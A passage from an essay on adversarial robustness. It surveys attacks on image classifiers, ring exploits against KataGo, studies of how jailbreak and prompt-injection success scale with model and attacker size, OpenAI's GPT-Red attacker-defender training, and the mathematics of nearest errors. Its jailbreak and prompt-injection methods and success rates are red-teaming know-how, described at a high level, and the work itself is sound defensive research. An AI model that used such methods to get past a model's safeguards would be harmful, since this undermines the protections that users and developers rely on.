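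Robustness has lagged behind ordinary accuracy when the best classifiers on each measure are compared, but it has kept pace among classifiers trained for robustness. Between 2018 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44 to 75 percent, which cut errors under attack by 56 percent. The best ordinary accuracy, achieved by different classifiers, rose from 93.6 to 99.5 percent, which cut ordinary errors by 92 percent. Classifiers with adversarial training averaged 87 percent on ordinary pictures in 2018, and the most robust one now gets 93.6 percent. Within this group, ordinary errors fell by about half and errors under attack by slightly more, although picking the latest classifier for its robustness favours this result a little.

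### Natural changes and deliberate ones

Without such training, a very capable classifier can have no robustness. OpenAI's CLIP model learned to match pictures with captions using 400 million examples from the web. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested it on six collections of pictures. It got 76.6 percent right on ImageNet and 89.1 percent on a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4, its score fell to zero on all six collections.

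The same team trained a larger model of this type on attacked pictures from the start, using about a billion pictures from the web. It scored 74.8 percent on ordinary ImageNet pictures, nearly as high as CLIP, and 60.0 percent under attack. On the renditions it scored 91.3 percent without an attack and 81.5 percent with one. So a model can be both broadly capable and fairly robust, but CLIP's breadth alone gave it no robustness to this attack.

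Chatbots that accept pictures often process them with CLIP or a similar model, and so inherit the weakness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adversarial training on a huge collection of pictures and text protects them better than scale alone. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which mostly covers smaller models of this kind, reports that more computation per answer can improve ordinary performance without improving performance under attack.

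Robustness to natural changes, by contrast, has risen with scale. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models on blurred pictures, artistic renditions, pictures partly hidden by geometric patterns and several other kinds of change. The team calls these changes attacks, but nobody searched for the version most damaging to a particular model, so they are tests on hard data. If $D$ is the number of training pictures, the average share of correct answers that the changes turned into errors was roughly

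$$55.5 - 3.16 \log_{10} D \ \text{ percent}$$

That gives 36 percent for the smallest training set (1.2 million pictures) and 23 percent for the largest (22 billion). A tenfold increase in network size went with a drop of about 13 points. The two effects overlap, because the larger networks also tended to have more training data. People still do better on at least some of these pictures. Six volunteers scored above 93 percent no matter how strongly a pattern covered the picture, while the scores of several models fell sharply under the faintest pattern.

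Ren and colleagues' rankings of image classifiers showed the same split. CLIP can recognise a fox in a painting, so it has learned something about foxes that does not depend on the texture of photographs, and it is unlikely to rely only on superficial clues. Yet it scored zero on adversarial robustness, which anyone who thinks this kind of learning should bring robustness has to explain.

### Robust classifiers and human categories

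If adversarial training made classifiers see as people do, robust classifiers should agree with people about unfamiliar pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers labelled differently. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

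People largely agreed with one another. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 percent of the time, while each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time. The four classifiers' scores had to average 50 percent, because each picture was a test between two classifiers and people could agree with only one. But none of the four stood out, whereas in a simulation, a classifier whose categories matched people's would have agreed with them about 87 percent of the time.

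Seventeen other robust classifiers allow a fairer comparison because they were not used to produce the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. The more robust of the seventeen agreed with people no more often than the rest.

Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers only close to natural photographs. It gives no direct guidance about stranger pictures, where people still have fairly definite opinions. Even perfect robust accuracy would therefore leave open whether a classifier has the concepts people have. This is consistent with the critics' view, since they argue that understanding brings robustness and never claimed the reverse.

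### Attacks on people and other primates

Altered pictures can also mislead people, as Elsayed and colleagues' 2018 experiment with the altered cat showed. Bartoldson and colleagues note that pictures made by attacking ordinary networks fool people only when time is short. Gaziv and colleagues found in 2023 that pictures made by attacking an adversarially trained network can mislead people who have extra time. Guo and colleagues reported in 2022 that small changes to a picture can also alter how neurons in the visual system of primates respond. A change in a neuron's response is weaker evidence than a wrong answer, since what an animal sees depends on many neurons.

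An attacker targeting a classifier has all its parameters and can try one alteration after another on the classifier itself. None of these experiments on people matches those conditions. Nobody has a person's parameters, so researchers usually attack a network and see whether the effect carries over to people. Such transferred attacks can be much weaker even between networks, as Crawford and colleagues found with their copies of one network.

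The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte has suggested that each brain may have its own weaknesses, which stay hidden because it is hard to target one person. Reznik and colleagues say their experiment cannot settle this. So nobody knows how often people would fail under a full attack, and without that figure it is hard to say how much the lag shows about machine understanding.

### Rings in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a leading free program, plays far better than any person. Its neural network evaluates positions directly, and a search then looks ahead through the moves that seem most promising.

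*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes training an opponent through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo. Amateurs can beat this opponent, yet it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. In these games KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small enemy group, and the opponent gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it.

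The opponent could still beat KataGo even when KataGo used up to ten million steps of search per move. The search follows the rules of capture exactly, but it concentrates on moves that the network ranks highly, so an error by the network can make it miss the danger. Other programs have the same flaw. An expert Go player on the team learned the strategy and convincingly beat a range of superhuman programs without a computer's help.

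KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, adding positions from known attacks to the program's training games. Tseng and colleagues tested the results in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They retrained an earlier opponent, which then won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The developer then added positions from the new attacks too. Another retrained opponent still won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, which had 16 times as much search per move. The ring in those games was bigger and more oblong.

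Tseng and colleagues also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a network with a different architecture. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Most of the reliable new attacks used rings again. Adversarial training made KataGo harder to beat, and Tseng and colleagues think it may have reduced the range of attacks that work. More such training might do more. Their results describe the KataGo of 2024, and later versions may be stronger.

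### Whether KataGo understands Go

Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily play the ring positions correctly. That makes KataGo's mistake harder to excuse than many mistakes by image classifiers. The stones are in plain view, so KataGo cannot be responding to a real pattern that people cannot see. It also does not have to choose from a restricted list of labels that could force it into an odd answer. Something inside the network could still be blocking its ability to judge groups, but it is unlikely to be a quirk of one architecture, since changing the architecture did not solve the problem.

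In KataGo's favour, it could hardly beat every human player without judging the safety of most groups correctly. Large rings are also uncommon in ordinary games, so its training may have included few of them. A doctor who has never seen a rare disease can misdiagnose it and still understand medicine.

The retraining weakens this comparison. A doctor who has studied the disease should recognise it in a patient of a different build, but KataGo trained on examples of rings and then lost to a ring of another shape. Zimmerli and colleagues found a similar limit when they retrained classifiers on pictures partly covered by coloured patterns. The retrained classifiers handled new arrangements of the patterns but not new colours.

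People's concept of capture covers groups of any shape, and a beginner can learn it in one lesson. KataGo appears to have something narrower, a collection of judgements that work for the kinds of group it has encountered often. As the strongest player in the world, it presumably understands something about Go. But its wins are not evidence that it has the beginner's general concept, because it was already superhuman when it was misjudging ring-shaped groups.

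## When attack and defence both scale

New opponents kept beating KataGo after its developer had trained it against earlier ones. Their win rates depended on both their own strength and KataGo's weakness, just as every attack success rate depends on both attacker and defender. To separate the two, researchers have to change one side at a time. Several teams have done this with language models, varying the size of the model and the computing power used to attack and defend it.

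### Size without safety training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) used two families of freely available models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The ten Pythia models have 14 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text, so they differ mainly in size. The Qwen2.5 models are newer and more capable, and the team used those with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They turned the models into classifiers and trained each on 20,000 labelled examples per task. The six tasks included spotting spam, judging whether an IMDB film review is positive, and checking whether the first word of a text is longer than the second.

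Each question has a right answer, so neither a faulty judge nor a weak refusal policy can explain the failures, though either might in a jailbreak study. The main attack appends a short string to the text, chosen by an automated search that uses the model's parameters. The attack success rate is the share of previously correct classifications that become wrong under attack.

On the film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 86 to about 96 percent. The largest model therefore made about a third as many errors as the smallest on unaltered reviews and less than a quarter as many under attack, so robustness improved at least as much as accuracy on this task.

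On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, the largest model made about a third as many ordinary errors as the smallest, but larger models did not seem any more robust. The larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews, but not on spam.

If the strong version of the capability view is right, errors under trivial attacks should fall about as fast as ordinary errors. They did on film reviews but not on word lengths, with the same models and the same kind of attack. Unequal safety training, which makes correlations across released models hard to interpret, cannot explain the difference, because these classifiers had none. Howe and colleagues adjusted the strength of the attack for each task so that it would not always succeed or always fail, so the success rates can be compared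 between model sizes but not between tasks.

Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5's chat models refuse harmful requests, and here larger models were steadily harder to jailbreak. They suspect this is because the chat models had already received safety training, and larger models learn more from each safety-training example.

### What models learn from attacked examples

The team tested that idea by adversarially training the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90 percent to below 20 percent after five rounds, and more rounds brought it below 5 percent for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually held steady or improved.

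Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computing power that the total was higher. When larger models started out more robust, they stayed more robust, but adversarial training did not widen the gap.

Tests on attacks that the models had not trained on were more revealing. Training on the main attack also protected models of every size against a weaker attack that works without access to the parameters. The team then moved the added string from the end of the text to a point 90 percent of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the string came at the beginning, the training did not reliably protect models of any size.

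A model that had learned to disregard meaningless strings would disregard them anywhere. The small models seem to have learned something closer to "distrust the end of the text", and the large ones something broader that still fell short of the general rule. Similarly, KataGo trained on rings but still lost to a ring of a new shape. The broader learning in the larger Pythia models fits the view that larger models understand more of what they are trained on.

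### The slope of the line

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues asked how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed 2 percent of the time against a Pythia spam classifier. They plotted that amount, $A$, against the computing power spent on adversarial training, $D$. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal multiples, and a straight line on such a plot means

$$\log A = \log k + s \log D, \qquad \text{or} \qquad A = k\,D^{\,s}$$

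Here $s$ is the slope of the line and $k$ sets its height. With a slope of 1, an attacker has to double its compute whenever the defender does to keep succeeding 2 percent of the time. The slope was below 1 for every model size.

Suppose the slope is 0.6, a figure invented to illustrate the arithmetic. When the defender doubles its spending, the attacker needs to spend $2^{0.6}$, or about 1.5, times as much to keep its success rate at 2 percent. If the attacker also doubles its spending, its success rate rises above 2 percent. After ten doublings, the defender is spending 1,024 times as much, and the attacker needs only 64 times as much to keep the same success rate. More defence still raises the spending an attack requires, but by a smaller factor than the defender's own spending.

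That holds for a model of fixed size, but larger models had higher lines, meaning a larger $k$. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that whenever the defender doubles its spending it also moves to a model whose $k$ is 1.5 times as high. The attacker must then spend 1.5 times as much to match the doubled spending and 1.5 times as much again because of the larger model, or about 2.3 times as much in total. An attacker who only doubles its spending falls behind. The defender can therefore gain an advantage even though every line has a slope below 1. Howe and colleagues think this could favour defenders in the long run if the trend continues.

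The forecast extends a trend from one task and one family of fairly small models, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack was new to the model. A higher line also doesn't necessarily mean that a larger model is harder to fool, because every step of these attacks involves running the model, and larger models take more compute to run. Counting steps instead of compute removes that effect. Before adversarial training, larger Pythia models did take more steps to break, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number, so attacking a larger Qwen2.5 model took more compute mostly because each step did.

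### Cheap attacks and expensive ones

The difference between how much computation an attack takes and how difficult it is matters again in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026). The study measured the computation needed to jailbreak a model, using 200 harmful requests and up to ten steps per request. The table compares Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. It gives the average computation per request, in trillions of arithmetic operations, by the point where the attack has succeeded on half the requests.

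| Attack | Computation, 0.5B model | Computation, 7B model | Requests broken within ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search using the model's parameters | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% → 73% |
| Rewriting by another language model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% → 97% |
| Ready-made disguises for the request | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% → 94% |

The search cost 20 times as much against the larger model as against the smaller one, while the ready-made disguises cost only 2.8 times as much. The larger model is about 15 times the size of the smaller one, so running it may account for most of the twentyfold increase. Ehghaghi and colleagues describe success rates as similar across sizes, which fits the two cheaper attacks, but the search's success rate fell by 26 points.

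An attacker who can choose will use the disguises, against which the larger model gained only five points. Size clearly improves robustness to the search in this family but hardly improves robustness to the disguises, so a study that used only one of these attacks would reach a conclusion that depended on which one it used.

The team also tested Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, at four stages of training. The disguises worked for every request to the base model, 50 percent after it had learned from example conversations, 67 percent after training on preferences between answers, and 90 percent after a final stage that rewards correct answers to checkable problems. The model's size stayed the same, so the later stages had undone much of the robustness gained from the example conversations. Extra safety training can also make a model more robust to one attack and less robust to another.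 Rewriting broke a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training on 75 percent of requests, down from 98 percent, but search broke it on 67 percent, up from 36 percent.

### When the attacker improves too

Attackers can also get stronger by becoming more capable. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models on both sides. They removed the safety training from 22 models so that these would act as attackers, and tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. Each attacker tried to talk its target into answering 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. The team measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

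More capable attackers succeeded more often, in nearly a straight line. Against the best attacker available, success declined gradually as targets approached its exam score of about 62 percent, and then dropped sharply once they passed it. What predicted success was the gap between the two models. For each target, Panfilov and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success rate}) = a + b\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \operatorname{logit}(\text{attacker's score}) - \operatorname{logit}(\text{target's score})$$

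where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, and $a$ and $b$ are constants.

If $a = 0$ and $b = 2$ (invented values), an attacker and a target that both score 60 percent on the exam give a success rate of 50 percent. If the target improves to 80 percent and the attacker stays the same, the rate falls to 12 percent. If the attacker also improves to 80 percent, the rate returns to 50 percent. Someone who saw only the two rates of 50 percent would conclude that nothing had changed, although the new target would have resisted the old attacker nearly nine times in ten.

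Chess ratings use a formula of the same shape. A player who improves and moves up to stronger tournaments may keep winning half of her games, but her rating still rises because it accounts for the strength of her opponents. Most published attack success rates have no such correction, and each generation of models faces attackers who have read about the last one and have better models to help them. Flat success rates are therefore poor evidence that models have stopped improving. To find out whether they have, someone has to test old and new models against the same attackers. Those attackers have to be strong enough to break the old models, and they can't be limited to tricks that the new models have already trained on.

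The trend that Panfilov and colleagues found has exceptions. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, and later Llama models lost that advantage, so a developer's choices can outweigh the capability gap between attacker and target. Attackers' success also correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology than in science and engineering, which suggests that the attacks worked partly by persuasion. The team forecasts that human attackers will become less effective as models become more capable than they are. This forecast assumes that people will keep attacking in much the same way as these models did, without stronger tools.

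### Stray sentences and false labels

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether larger models are more robust. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and help to train it. They compared three models from one series, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, none of which had received adversarial training as far as they knew. When they searched for small edits that would make a bad answer outscore a good one, the 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. They also inserted unrelated sentences into good answers, and this raised the score more often in larger models.

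Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Bigger Is Safer*. Language models can pick up a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt. The team falsified some of those labels and recorded the largest share of false labels at which a model still got 70 percent of its answers right. With eight examples per prompt, the share was 44 percent for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, 51 percent at 1.5 billion and 59 percent at 3 billion. With four examples, however, the share was slightly higher for the 3-billion model (60 percent) than for the 7-billion one (57 percent).

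Zhang and colleagues also prove that the interference a much simplified, single-layer model is guaranteed to withstand grows at least as fast as the square root of its capacity, so four times the capacity guarantees twice the tolerance. Unlike the proof, the experiments on real models do not cover the worst case, because nobody searched for the most damaging choice of labels to falsify.

The experiments on real models have two further weaknesses. First, the measure itself guarantees part of the 0.90 correlation between tolerance and ordinary accuracy across 21 models from five families. A model that gets fewer than 70 percent right with correct labels fails the test before anyone has falsified a label. Second, a model with a tolerance above 50 percent is probably relying on what it already knew about the subject. When 59 percent of the labels are false, most of the examples point to the wrong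 answer, so a model that learned the task from them should get it wrong.

That helps to reconcile the two papers. Larger models know more about a subject, and that knowledge can make up for bad examples. It is less clear why knowing more should stop a reward model from raising its score when a stray sentence appears, and it did not in the three models that Tamber and colleagues compared. Their comparison shows that larger models are not always more robust, though three models are too few to establish that this weakness generally grows with size.

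Tamber and colleagues also show that a weak attacker can make a defence look better than it is. They gave adversarial training to a model that finds relevant passages for a search engine, then attacked it with a small search of at most about 8,000 candidate texts and a large one of up to 131,000. The defence seemed to reduce attack success much more under the small search. A researcher with little compute could therefore report, in good faith, a large gain in robustness that an attacker with more compute would mostly erase.

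### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since trained attacker and defender together on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that learns to find prompt injections by playing against a varied group of other models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works, and the defenders earn one when they resist it and finish their task. Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent flagship models.

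In a smaller trial of the method, the attack success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Someone watching only that rate could have missed that both sides were improving, so the team tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Later attackers did better against nearly every defender, early or late, and the defenders' scores on separate tests rose almost without interruption.

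OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), shows how much a model's measured robustness can vary with the attacker. In a copy of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues had reported on, human attackers broke GPT-5.1 in 13 percent of scenarios, while GPT-Red broke it in 84 percent.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user and tries to override its developer's instructions. Wallace and colleagues report that attacks hidden in material the model reads succeed less than 4 percent of the time, in the same setting where GPT-Red had done so well against GPT-5.1. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary capability.

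The protection was weaker against unfamiliar attacks. Wallace and colleagues kept some of the strongest attacks, and some whole areas of work, out of the training. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 and 89 percent of attacks, although scoring errors sometimes made a perfect result impossible. GPT-Red had also finished training before it attacked GPT-5.6. It could adjust its attacks to the new model, but a successor trained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better, as retrained opponents did against KataGo. The team writes that robustness "remains far from solved".

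The GPT-Red results weaken the critics' inference from a persistent weakness to a lack of understanding. OpenAI's models were highly vulnerable to GPT-Red up to GPT-5.5 and far less so one release later, after the company had spent heavily on the problem. A weakness that training reduces so quickly may have persisted mainly because developers had not trained hard enough against it. Critics can reply that GPT-5.6 learned to recognise many attacks without gaining a general grasp of whose instructions to follow. Its uneven results on unfamiliar attacks are consistent with that reading.

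### Simple tricks

A sceptic can accept that a chess player may understand the game well and still lose to strong opponents, but object that some of these attackers are weak. If a grandmaster kept losing to a beginner who knew one trick, people would wonder how well she understood the game. On this view, a system that understands should not fail against a weak attacker with a simple trick, and progress among attackers does not excuse such a failure.

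An attack can be easy to use but hard to find. The string that fooled Howe and colleagues' classifiers was only ten tokens long, but finding it took a search with full access to the model. Likewise, the amateur who beat a superhuman Go program used a strategy that a computer had discovered. Such cases show that the weakness is real and easy to exploit once found, but not that a weak attacker could have found it.

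The ready-made disguises are a better example, because they require no search and still worked on 94 percent of requests to the 7-billion-parameter model. But as with other jailbreaks, their success may reflect the model's refusal training more than its understanding. The sceptic also has less evidence from prompt injection in the newest models. When OpenAI replayed the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them.

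The sceptic's best evidence comes from Tamber and colleagues, who inserted sentences picked at random from Wikipedia and a collection of web passages into answers, so no strong attacker was involved. The reward models had no request to refuse, and anyone can see that an unrelated sentence does not improve an answer. But the insertions seldom work. In a 3-billion-parameter reward model that the team trained itself, they raised the score 2.3 percent of the time, and only 0.03 percent of the time after the model was trained on such insertions. The sceptic is right that these errors should not happen, but they are rare, and a little training nearly eliminated them.

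## How rare errors give an attacker enough

A failure as rare as the one that remained in Tamber and colleagues' retrained reward model hardly matters in ordinary use, but an attacker can search for it. Fairly simple mathematics shows how much an attacker can achieve by searching, and why a system can eliminate nearly all its errors and still become only slightly harder to attack, regardless of what it understands.

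### The distance to the nearest error

Suppose we add random noise to every colour value of a picture that a classifier labels correctly. The noise on each value follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the classifier mislabels a share $p$ of the noisy versions, where $p$ is less than half. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, asked how far a typical noisy version is from the nearest picture that the classifier gets wrong.

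The easiest case is a flat boundary at distance $t$ from the original picture, with all the errors beyond it. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and that part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$. A noisy version is an error when this number exceeds $t$. If $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$, then

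$$p = \Phi(-t/\sigma), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Half of the noisy versions lie on the boundary's side of the original, and all of those are within $t$ of an error.

Real error regions have complicated shapes, but a theorem that Christer Borell published in 1975 covers them all. Among regions that contain a given share of the noisy versions, one with a flat boundary has the fewest noisy versions close to it. For an error region $E$ of any shape, the share of noisy versions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of an error is therefore

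$$P\,[\,\text{distance to } E \le \varepsilon\,] \ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

When $\varepsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the right-hand side is $\Phi(0) = 1/2$. So for any classifier, at least half of the noisy versions lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ of an error.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the noise typically moves the image a distance of $\sigma\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about $388\sigma$. The table compares that with the distance to an error.

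| Share of noisy versions mislabelled | At least half lie this close to an error | As a share of the noise's length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.72σ | 1.0% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 1.2% |

From the first row to the last, the error rate falls by a factor of 10,000, but the distance only doubles. Doubling it again would require an error rate of about one in $10^{21}$. If $\sigma$ is a tenth of the range from black to white, the noise is plainly visible. Yet at that $\sigma$, a change of length $4.75\sigma$ spread evenly over the picture would alter each value by only about a third of a step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

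The theorem applies to the noisy versions and not to the original picture, which could be far from every error. Ford and colleagues have only measurements for original pictures. They found the noise level at which a classifier mislabelled 1 percent of a picture's noisy versions, then searched for the error nearest to the original. In most cases, it was about as far away as it would be if the boundary between correct and incorrect labels were flat. One classifier labelled 0.1 percent of the noisy versions of a panda picture "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest poodle error at a distance of 0.246 from the original, and the search found one at 0.189. Both distances are much smaller than the length of the noise, which was about 31.

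The flat boundary describes many classifiers well, but not all. A digit classifier with adversarial training resisted small changes to the original pictures, yet it got only 78 percent right under heavy noise, compared with 97 percent for an ordinary classifier.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also simply keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

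$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

In the prompt injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues recorded attack success rates of 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. At those rates, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 8 attempts on Gemini and 139 on Claude. That is a real improvement, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts would still break Claude 99.3 percent of the time. The chance of a model resisting all 1,000 attempts is practically zero for Gemini and 0.7 percent for Claude.

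Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong over many attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for Claude on a Gray Swan benchmark of especially strong attacks. Attacks succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the rate would be 38 percent with ten attempts, close to the measured result, but 99 percent with a hundred.

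The most likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose attacks succeed 10 percent of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest. The overall success rate is 5 percent, so the formula predicts that a hundred attempts will break 99 percent of tasks, but they cannot break more than half. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in models that attempt problems repeatedly. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average over problems of unequal difficulty can shrink far more slowly.

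But attackers also learn from their failures and share what works, which can reduce the number of attempts they need. In the 2025 agent competition that *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes, a single query from the organisers' collection of effective attacks produced violations on 20 to 60 percent of the targeted behaviours. Ten queries produced violations on nearly all the behaviours for most models. The figures of 8 and 139 attempts are therefore best read as illustrations of how little a low failure rate protects against a persistent attacker.

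### Two spheres

The Gaussian bound starts from errors on noisy pictures, and a classifier might do much better on ordinary ones. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task where accuracy on ordinary inputs alone determines how close the errors must be. A network receives a point in 500 dimensions and must tell whether it lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 with the same centre.

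A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search still found errors on the spheres, so the misclassified points were legitimate inputs. On average, a point on the inner sphere was 0.18 from the nearest error, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model of any design gets a share $a$ of the inner sphere right, where $a$ is at least half but less than 1, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

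$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator. Even if a model's errors all sit in one cap around the north pole, a cap that holds 1 percent of the surface has to reach almost down to the equator, where most of the points are. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1 percent and 0.21 for one in a million.

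A second network in the same paper offers the critics some support. It was simple enough for the team to see exactly what it had learned. It rotated each point, squared the 500 coordinates, multiplied each square by a weight and compared the total with 1. Such a network classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After the network had trained on a million examples, well over half of its weights were outside that range, yet it made no errors on another 20 million random points. On a typical point, the weights that were too high offset those that were too low, but an attacker only has to find a point where they do not. Gilmer and colleagues describe such a model as "misunderstanding" the task despite its impressive accuracy. When the network trained on 50 million points, all its weights fell within the range, so there were no errors for an attacker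 to find.

They also started this network with correct weights and continued ordinary training, which targets average-case performance. The training lowered the average penalty but made worst-case performance worse. After 1,000 steps, the search could find errors again.

The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, and pictures are not. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed an imaginary set of errors that covered 1 percent of the pictures and was on average 6.59 away from a picture. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 percent had errors only 1.3 away. Geometry therefore allows a digit classifier to be about five times as robust at a similar accuracy, so something else must explain the difference. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) similarly concludes from real datasets that this kind of geometry is "not the sole reason" for the weakness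 of existing classifiers.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that real classes of pictures occupy such a tiny part of the space of possible pictures that a well-known theorem of this type yields no usable limit. Attacks still got easier as pictures got larger. The team prepared the same photographs at sizes from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels and trained classifiers at each size. For the most robust classifiers, the average squared change per colour value that an attack needed fell by a factor of 6 to more than 20, depending on the collection. It is still unclear whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

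### When accuracy costs robustness

A model can be perfect on both measures in Gilmer's task, but not in the one that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. In their task, every input belongs to class A or class B and contains one strong clue that is right 95 percent of the time and that the attacker cannot reverse. It also contains many faint clues. Each is nearly worthless alone, but together they give the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. The attacker can make all the faint clues point to the wrong class by shifting each one slightly.

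In 5 percent of ordinary class A inputs, the strong clue points to B and the faint ones point to A. When an attacker reverses the faint clues of a class B input, the result is usually exactly the same combination. The classifier cannot tell the two apart, so each time it resists the attack it must get the matching ordinary input wrong. If it may be wrong on only 1 percent of ordinary inputs, it can give up at most a fifth of that 5 percent, and so it can be right on at most a fifth of the corresponding 95 percent of attacked inputs:

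$$\text{robust accuracy} \ \le\ \frac{0.95}{0.05} \times 1\% = 19\%$$

Raising a classifier's ordinary accuracy from 96 to 99 percent lowers its maximum robust accuracy from 76 to 19 percent. More data does not help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness is built into the task. The task's faint clues resemble the predictive patterns in photographs that people cannot see, so it plausibly illustrates how training for accuracy could favour fragile evidence.

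The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on no clue being both sturdy and fully reliable. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, doubt that this is true of real pictures. In CIFAR-10, any two training pictures with different labels differ by at least 54 in some colour value, while the usual attack can change each value by at most 8. They prove that when classes are this far apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They blame the loss of accuracy on existing training methods, which produce classifiers whose performance carries over poorly to new pictures. The proof gives no practical way to find the perfect classifier, and gaps between the pictures in a collection do not guarantee gaps between all possible pictures. Still, it is a good reason not to treat the conflict as inevitable in image recognition.

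### The size of a smooth model

A model is easier to protect if its output changes gradually as its input changes. Mathematicians measure this with the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most that the output can change per unit of distance. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. For $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions and a model with $m$ parameters, they prove that, apart from constants and logarithms,

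$$L \ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{m}}$$

Merely fitting $n$ examples takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a small $L$ takes about $nd$.

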